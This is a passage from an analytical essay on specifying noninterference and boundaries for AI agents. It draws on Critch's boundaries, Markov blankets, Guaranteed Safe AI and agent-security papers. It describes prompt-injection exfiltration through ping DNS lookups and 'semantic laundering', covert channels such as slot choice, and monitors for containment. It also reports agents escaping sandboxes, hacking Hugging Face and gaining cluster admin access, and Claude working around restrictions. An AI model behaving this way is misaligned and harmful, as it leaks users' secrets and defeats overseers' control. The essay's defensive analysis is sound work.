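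Critch conditions on the rest of the world's complete state, so infiltration can be positive only if the next state depends on the environment. But it can also be zero when there is such a dependence. Yasuoka and Terauchi (2011), in *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow*, prove the corresponding result for programs, that zero conditional mutual information is equivalent to noninterference if every input has a positive probability. The first and last rows of the table break that condition.

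Correlation can also hide a route. Suppose the stranger transmits half the time and always sounds a tone with the code, so that the person's hearing registers the same bit as the radio. E then adds no information once we know P, so infiltration is zero even though the dose depends only on the radio. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) gives a similar example, in which a measure of this type is 0 bits although the causal influence should be 1 bit.

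*Information Flows?* (2015) objects that conditional mutual information can credit one source with an effect that two sources produce jointly. If the pump releases a dose exactly when the radio bit and the tone differ, and both are fair and independent, the radio bit alone gives no information about the dose. Infiltration, however, is 1 bit. That seems the right answer for a boundary, since changing the radio signal changes the dose.

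Averaging over time can also hide a single harmful step. If one step in a million lets through a full bit and the others let through nothing, the average is a millionth of a bit, even if that one step kills the person. Taking the maximum over steps avoids this.

A reader of Critch's series wanted to apply its formulas to Lenia, a simulated world in which gliding patterns hold their shape, but saw a problem with choosing φ. If φ contains only a glider crossing empty space, many arbitrary ways of dividing up the world have low infiltration. Adding bullets for the glider to dodge rules out these accidental boundaries, but requires someone to decide which dangers to include. The reader concluded that boundaries need a causal model of that world's mechanisms and tests that intervene on them. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) makes a related complaint about the use of Markov blankets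 in biology, that flexible definitions obscure the difference between observing a system and intervening on it.

*A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) proves that noninterference corresponds to the absence of a causal effect, so it is already a property about interventions. The paper uses this result to study what companies such as Google do with people's data. An analyst who can't reset Google to the same starting state sends many copies of each input sequence and statistically compares the outputs for different sequences. This can reveal interference, but the paper leaves detecting noninterference to future work.

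One could also keep mutual information and change the input distribution. *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity* (2016) describes two ways to measure the strength of a causal link regardless of how often each input occurs. One replaces the observed inputs with uniformly random ones, and the other uses whichever input distribution maximizes mutual information. Both measures give 1 bit for the pump in every row of the table. The second measure is zero exactly when no input changes the probabilities of any output, which is probabilistic noninterference.

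By that standard, however, nobody has an intact boundary, since a bullet can always get through skin. A person's safety depends on whether anyone fires, and φ captures that. Mutual information also distinguishes small leaks from large ones. Yasuoka and Terauchi compare a login program that checks one guess against a two-bit password with a program that prints the password. The first leaks about 0.81 bits and the second leaks 2, but noninterference rejects both. The dependence on φ is useful for describing ordinary life but dangerous for predicting what a capable AI might do, because such an AI may find routes that no past history contains. The plan in davidad's 2022 draft would reduce this danger by requiring a policy to be safe under the worst of a set of probability models, if the set includes a model with the radio in it.

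### Whether agents have Markov blankets

Information flow control starts with domains that are already defined, but an AI that protects boundaries must identify them. Critch calls a boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket". A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates two other sets, so someone who knows the blanket's values can learn nothing more about one side from the other.

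Demski (2023), in *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, presents an argument by Sam Eisenstat that a Markov blanket can't serve as the boundary of anything that moves in response to its surroundings. In a model whose variables are places at particular times, a blanket is a fixed set of those variables. But a grasshopper may jump left or right depending on what it sees, and its skin will be in different places in each case. Observing the jump doesn't help, because the model determines the blanket before anything is observed. We could give the grasshopper its own variable wherever it goes, but we would first need another way to identify the grasshopper.

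John Wentworth replied that a blanket can be any random variable that separates the two sides, not just a set of places. His example was "the temperature of the skin, wherever the skin is". Demski accepted much of this and qualified the post's title, but pointed out that such variables need not fit into a causal model. Without one, it is hard to tell which parts of the boundary are inputs and which are outputs, a distinction Critch needs for A and P. A commenter suggested restoring the distinction by deriving the high-level variables from a low-level causal model so that interventions stay consistent between the two. Critch's own definition already allows the boundary to be a function of the whole world state, so it can follow the grasshopper, but someone still has to specify the function.

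In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues criticise what people infer from Markov blankets, focusing on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living things persist by minimising a quantity called free energy. They separate "Pearl blankets", which are features of a scientist's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries in the world. Statistics supports only the first kind. The second kind requires added assumptions about the world, and the argument then depends on those assumptions.

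Critch rejects Friston's assumption that organisms minimise free energy, partly because many organisms settle for good enough, but hopes that boundaries have a relatively objective meaning, so the objection applies here too. Critch's definition also requires a decision process that keeps the system going, which excludes a rock. *Understanding agency through Markov blankets* points out that a rock has clear boundaries too. A commenter replied that a hammer easily destroys the rock's blanket, while a person acts on the world to preserve theirs.

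*Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022) argues that organisms continually destroy and regenerate their boundaries, and concludes that stable Markov blankets are not a feature of organisms. Boundaries as Critch defines them can survive a change of molecules because they consist of features and only have to hold approximately. Gradual cases are harder. One of Critch's readers asked when a baby acquires a boundary and how a dying person's fades. In a comment on Lakin and davidad's dialogue, Evan Miyazono asked whether euthanasia always violates a boundary, and how much alcohol one person can give another before it becomes a violation. Miyazono suspects that for some boundaries, such as property rights, several definitions would work and people will have to choose one. Developers could then build systems to respect the boundaries that local law already protects.

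## Obstacles to specifying noninterference for open-world AI agents

Even if people agreed on which boundaries an AI should respect, developers would still have to specify them for an agent that browses the web, sends messages and runs unfamiliar software. Noninterference is a precise way to do this, but its theorems assume that somebody has already listed the system's outputs, labels and components. Developers of open-world agents need a substitute for each of these lists.

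### No closed system

Rushby's definition covers only the domains that somebody has listed, and there is no complete list of observers for an agent on the internet. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives an example from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent needed a person's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not for `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds. `ping` first looks up the computer's name, and whoever runs the name server sees the request. An attacker's instruction, hidden in a code file, made the agent send out secrets inside such a lookup. The designers knew about `ping` but overlooked the name server's operator as an observer.

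In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple (davidad), Skalse and colleagues propose to fill this gap with a world model, a mathematical description of how an AI system affects its surroundings. They combine it with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model, or a bound on the probability that it does. Without a world model, a verifier can only prove which outputs follow which inputs, and safety usually depends on what the outputs then cause. The specification may be a hyperproperty, so it could be noninterference. But the world model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification. For noninterference, we can infer, that means every route by which an observer might learn something.

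Dalrymple (2024) writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of the ARIA programme, that teams of people must audit the world model because every proof depends on it.

In reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets a specification in the model for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this bound is about 37% for ε = 0.001 and 99.9% for ε = 0.000001. However, it is hard to see how anyone would measure ε for an agent on the open internet.

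They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. This does not seem to follow, because a plan needs only one route that works, while a guarantee has to cover every route. A model that is good enough for planning may therefore be too narrow for a proof. It is harder to dispute their remaining reply, that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world and a world model at least makes them explicit, so people can check them.

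*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, argues that the model can be inexact as long as it rules out nothing that can really happen. For example, a model may include the bound that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting its value. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, one would check whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell, and accept that the test also rules out some useful gene therapies.

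Such loose models work for preventing harm but can fail for secrecy. Suppose the only constraint in a model of a data centre is that the server room stays below 50 degrees. The AI's computers run hot when it works on one secret project and cool when it works on another, and an outsider can read the thermometer. In the model, any temperature below 50 can occur with either project, so the reading doesn't rule out either one and generalized noninterference holds. In reality, the outsider can tell from the reading which project the AI is working on. This is another case of the refinement paradox, in which the real world refines the model. A noninterference proof over a loose world model therefore needs a definition that is preserved under refinement, such as observational determinism, and such a definition is very hard to satisfy on the internet.

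Developers can avoid much of this by drawing the system's edge around the agent's software instead of the world. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* places enforcement at the "action boundary", the interfaces through which an agent reads files, runs commands or uses the network, which a developer can list. To protect secrets, a cautious developer can then assume that anything that crosses the boundary becomes public unless it goes to an approved recipient. Running `ping` then counts as publishing the hostname, and the developer doesn't need to know how name servers work.

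This approach does not cover harms that depend on what happens after an action leaves the software. *Modularizing Reasoning about AI Capabilities via Abstract Dijkstra Monads* (Omar, Ferris and Madhavapeddy) divides the work similarly in its proposal for Bastion, an operating system for AI agents. In its example, an agent carries out environmental projects to earn biodiversity credits. Access rules stop the agent from altering sensor data to hide habitat loss, and flow rules stop it from revealing to poachers where vulnerable species live. Detailed causal modelling is needed only to check that a project will have its intended effects.

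### Data without labels

Most data carries no security label. Web pages aren't marked with how far to trust them, and forwarded emails aren't marked with whether the original author wanted them shared. Treating all outside data as untrusted is a workable default for integrity. The equivalent default for confidentiality is to treat all data as secret, which would prevent an agent from repeating even a weather forecast. Designers therefore rely on whatever information the source provides, such as a repository's privacy setting. Digital signatures help only partly because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, they establish a document's origin but not its safety or correctness.

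A label can also get lost when a model rewrites the text. In a test case from *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), a research agent reads a page with a hidden instruction to include a confidential patient note in its report, reworded in an analyst's style. The report then contains the note's meaning but none of its sentences, so a tracker that looks for copied text finds nothing. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) calls this "semantic laundering" and gives a chain of rewordings:

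1. "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication"
2. "Resolved authentication issue in flagship project"
3. "Improved login security"

A tracker that searches for the confidential name "Titan" would drop the label after the first sentence. The third sentence is a less clear case because most of the secret is gone, and whether it should keep the label depends on what the reader already knows.

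NeuroTaint, the detector in *Ghost in the Agent*, compares meanings instead of words. That catches the reworded patient note, but an attacker can try to fool its similarity score. FIDES and LLMbda instead label a reply according to what the model has read, so rewording can't remove the label. *Ghost in the Agent* objects that such systems can't tell the leaking report from a harmless one produced by the same sequence of steps.

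The definitions also imply a problem with trained weights. Every reply depends on the weights, which depend on an enormous number of documents. By Denning's rule, the weights' label would be the join of those documents' labels. Strangers wrote much of that text, so every reply would count as untrusted before the conversation began. Agent frameworks leave the weights out of the label calculation. This is defensible for integrity, because a theorem like the one Garby and colleagues proved holds even if an attacker chooses the model's replies.

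Treating a model's weights as a fixed part of the system leaves a gap in confidentiality. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient notes, and someone asks it about a neighbour in a conversation labelled public. The noninterference theorem compares two runs with the same weights, so the neighbour's diagnosis can appear in both without violating noninterference. A file server that starts up with a secret file already readable has the same flaw. A crude remedy is to give the whole model the join of its training data's labels, meaning the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as each of them. A model trained on patient notes could then talk only to people who may read all of the notes.

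### An assistant that books an appointment

People use agents so that what the agent reads will affect what it does. Suppose a patient asks an assistant to read her medical notes and book the appointment she needs. The notes are high and the clinic's booking desk is low. Noninterference compares runs that differ only in the notes:

```
notes: chest pain on exertion   ->  booking: cardiology, Tuesday 09:20
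notes: rash on both arms        ->  booking: dermatology, Thursday 11:00
```

The desk sees different bookings, so the assistant violates noninterference. To comply, it would have to make the same booking whatever the notes contained, or none at all. The policy therefore needs an exception for the booking, and the rest of the errand needs more:

| Recipient | What it may learn | Condition |
|---|---|---|
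| Booking desk | Name, department and time | The patient has asked for an appointment |
| Insurer | Department and date | The insurance requires approval in advance |
| Shared family calendar | That she is busy, and when | None |
| Taxi company | Pick-up time and destination | The patient wants a ride |

Even a modest table entry can reveal a lot. If the destination is a cancer centre, the taxi company learns roughly what the booking desk learns. Nearly all of the specification is now in the table, and noninterference adds only that the assistant may reveal nothing else from the notes. *AgentSecBench* (2026) adapts noninterference to agents by including such exceptions in its definition as an "allowed leakage function".

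Girrens and Wang warn that the guarantee provided by detailed policies depends on people writing each tool's policy correctly and completely. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that the policies an agent needs keep changing. The developer of a phone app can request permissions for a fixed purpose, but an agent receives its task in ordinary language, and the task may change along the way. The meaning of words such as "sensitive" also depends on context. The paper treats translating a user's words into a formal policy as an open problem, partly because language is ambiguous and any automatic check of the translation is probabilistic.

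Splitting the work among several agents reduces the need for exceptions but doesn't remove it. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents on more than 9,000 abstract tasks, without using a language model. An agent that saw sensitive data kept the sensitive label from then on. The study measured the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran under that label.

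Teams did best when their members could communicate directly, because data then did not raise the labels of intermediaries. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, routing messages through a central agent added about 5 percentage points to the share, compared with an ideal network for each task, and arranging the agents in a ring added about 3. Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents also helped. So did larger teams, but 5 fully connected agents have 10 links to monitor and 20 have 190. Even the ideal network left some calls restricted, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that agent systems need declassification too. In the appointment example, one agent could read the notes and another could contact the clinic, but the second agent would still have to know which department to ask for.

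A list of exceptions can still be a strong specification if each release is narrow. Suppose the clinic has 8 departments with 32 free slots each. A booking is then one of 256 possible messages and can carry 8 bits, but naming the department takes only 3. A compromised assistant could use the other 5 to encode something else from the notes, such as a past addiction, in its choice of slot. If ordinary code always books the earliest free slot, the assistant can only name a department or fail to book. Those 9 possible outcomes reveal at most log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits, leaving timing aside.

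*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a similar limit for much more powerful systems. The AI must supply a proof that its solution is the only correct one. It can then only give that solution or decline, which is a one-bit choice.

Choosing the department still takes judgement, since no formula derives it from the notes, so the patient may have to approve it. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software for running agents in which a person's approval of a sensitive release covers one exact message to one recipient and works only once. That would suit the booking, but if the assistant asked about every row of the table, the patient might start approving without reading. Kravchenko and colleagues name approval fatigue as a drawback of requiring human approval for everything.

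### People as the protected side

The appointment policy protects the patient's data, but boundary theories aim to protect the patient herself. Under Critch's definition, influence that arrives through the senses does not violate a boundary, so an assistant could talk her out of a necessary operation without violating hers. Flow policies have the same weakness, because a policy that lets the assistant speak to her also lets its words affect her, and the policy's labels do not distinguish advice from manipulation.

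Dalrymple and colleagues give a direct ban on harmful advice as an example of a rule that is hard to formalise. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world. Forbidding advice that the AI believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

The world model must often include people too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing a person by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This seems to create a dilemma for speech. A set wide enough to guarantee that it covers the person's actual behaviour would include responding to "good morning" by walking into traffic, so the proof would fail for any assistant that speaks. Excluding such reactions means making claims about how people respond to words, and a specification against manipulation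 needs the same kind of theory.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* largely concedes this point. It argues that natural language is too open a domain for a formal safety specification, and it doesn't present the approach as promising for chatbots. It recommends the approach for problems such as managing electricity grids and supply chains, where the science is solid and the outcome doesn't depend on particular individuals' behavior. AI systems that might exploit human psychology would stay in containment, and only their verified solutions would leave it, subject to the one-bit limit.

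Limiting an AI to one-bit answers restricts each answer, but thirty of them together can select any of about a billion messages. Even a single wrong answer can be fatal, for example if the question is whether a mushroom is safe to eat. Requiring a proof of correctness is meant to prevent false answers, but few everyday questions have provable answers.

Flow control could still enforce a narrower rule, though this is an extrapolation from the definitions. Manipulation probably works better on people whose weaknesses the manipulator knows. A policy could label a person's private profile high and the assistant's messages to her low. The assistant would then have to give her the same message whatever her debts, fears or browsing history, and testers could look for violations by comparing runs with different profiles. This rule might suit a shop's sales assistant. It could not apply to the medical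 assistant, which has to use the notes, and it would not stop a message that manipulates everyone alike.

### Updates, new tools and partner agents

Agents change after their developers have checked them. Suppose the first version of the medical assistant picks a free slot at random, and an update makes it pick earlier slots for more serious conditions. The old version could have made any booking that the new one makes, so the update is a refinement in the ordinary sense. Yet the booking desk can now estimate from the date how ill the patient is. Connecting the agent to a new tool or partner agent can also create a leak, even if each component is secure, as in the example of the two counting machines.

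According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, one advantage of explicit policies is that developers can tighten them safely, because every action that was already forbidden stays forbidden. This is true of actions, but a tighter policy can still reveal more information. Suppose an administrator forbids the assistant from booking online for patients with an infectious disease. The assistant can now do less, but anyone who knows the rule can infer from a missing booking that a patient may have such a disease.

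These problems become much smaller if the guarantee does not depend on the model's behaviour. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as an untrusted component and calls for a security argument that holds across models. The LLMbda theorem has this form, so it already covers any model that an update installs.

A theorem that an agent is secure for every model still holds after the model is updated. That may not be true of a theorem that the agent is secure when its model may give any reply. If "secure" has a possibilistic meaning, the security could depend on replies that the update removes. Even the first, stronger theorem assumes that the model stays fixed during the runs being compared. If a provider keeps training the model on users' conversations, one user's secret could affect the replies that another user receives, and the theorem would not cover that flow.

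The same approach can cover new tools. Zhang built Agent libOS on the principle that an agent may change what it can ask for, but not what it may affect or where its information may flow. An agent can write new tools, but the tools' requests go through the same checks as before. Messages between agents in the system keep their labels, so an agent can't remove a label by passing a secret through a helper agent. Zhang recorded no unauthorised effects in an evaluation of 33 tasks.

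The system does not control what a trusted recipient, such as a partner agent run by another company, does with data after delivery, so the sender can only decide what to send. Someone must also label each new data source and write a policy for each new tool, and no theorem about the model shows that these labels and policies are correct. Omar and colleagues expect proofs about different capabilities to combine easily if the capabilities are separable, but warn that other capabilities might interact.

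### Agents that search for gaps

Each of these guarantees omits some channel, such as timing or room temperature. Ordinary software is unlikely to exploit an omitted channel unless somebody designed it to, but a capable agent pursuing a goal may find one on its own.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a 2026 incident involving agents that OpenAI was running in separate sandboxes during training and evaluation, with some of the models' safeguards switched off. The sandboxes shared a service for downloading software packages, which the agents used to exchange messages between runs and to get around the limits on their network access. The service was a storage channel, much like the file locks that Lampson described in 1973. The agents then broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.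 No outside attacker directed them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports less severe cases in which Claude worked around restrictions on websites and in its own tools.

In reply, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the OpenAI incident shows faulty containment, not that containment is impossible. The package service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf, so some requests escaped the checks, and it gave supposedly isolated runs a shared place to write. The seL4 proof already assumes hostile software, so within the part of the machine it describes, a more capable agent gains an advantage only where an assumption is false. This favours small enforcement mechanisms with few assumptions, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that containment is particularly hard to validate when it depends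 on large, general-purpose services.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* guards against errors in the world model by adding a monitor that compares the running system with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious policy if they differ. In one design, a powerful AI keeps control only while a simple backup controller could still return the system to safety, so the proof has to cover only the next few steps.

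A monitor with a backup controller is better suited to protecting an electricity grid than to keeping a secret. Interference can't be detected from a single run, so the monitor may miss a leak that stays within the predicted range, as the server room's temperature did. Once an observer has learned a secret, the backup controller can't undo the leak.

Defenders can also use AI to search. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests using narrow AI systems to find gaps and inconsistencies in specifications. Andrew Dickson, one of the critics it answers, accepts that AI will help with proofs but thinks many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification. For noninterference, the difficulty is a channel missing from the model, which a theorem prover working from that model can't find. AI agents might reveal it by experimenting on the real system, as analysts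 do with Google's services, but they could not rule out other missing channels.
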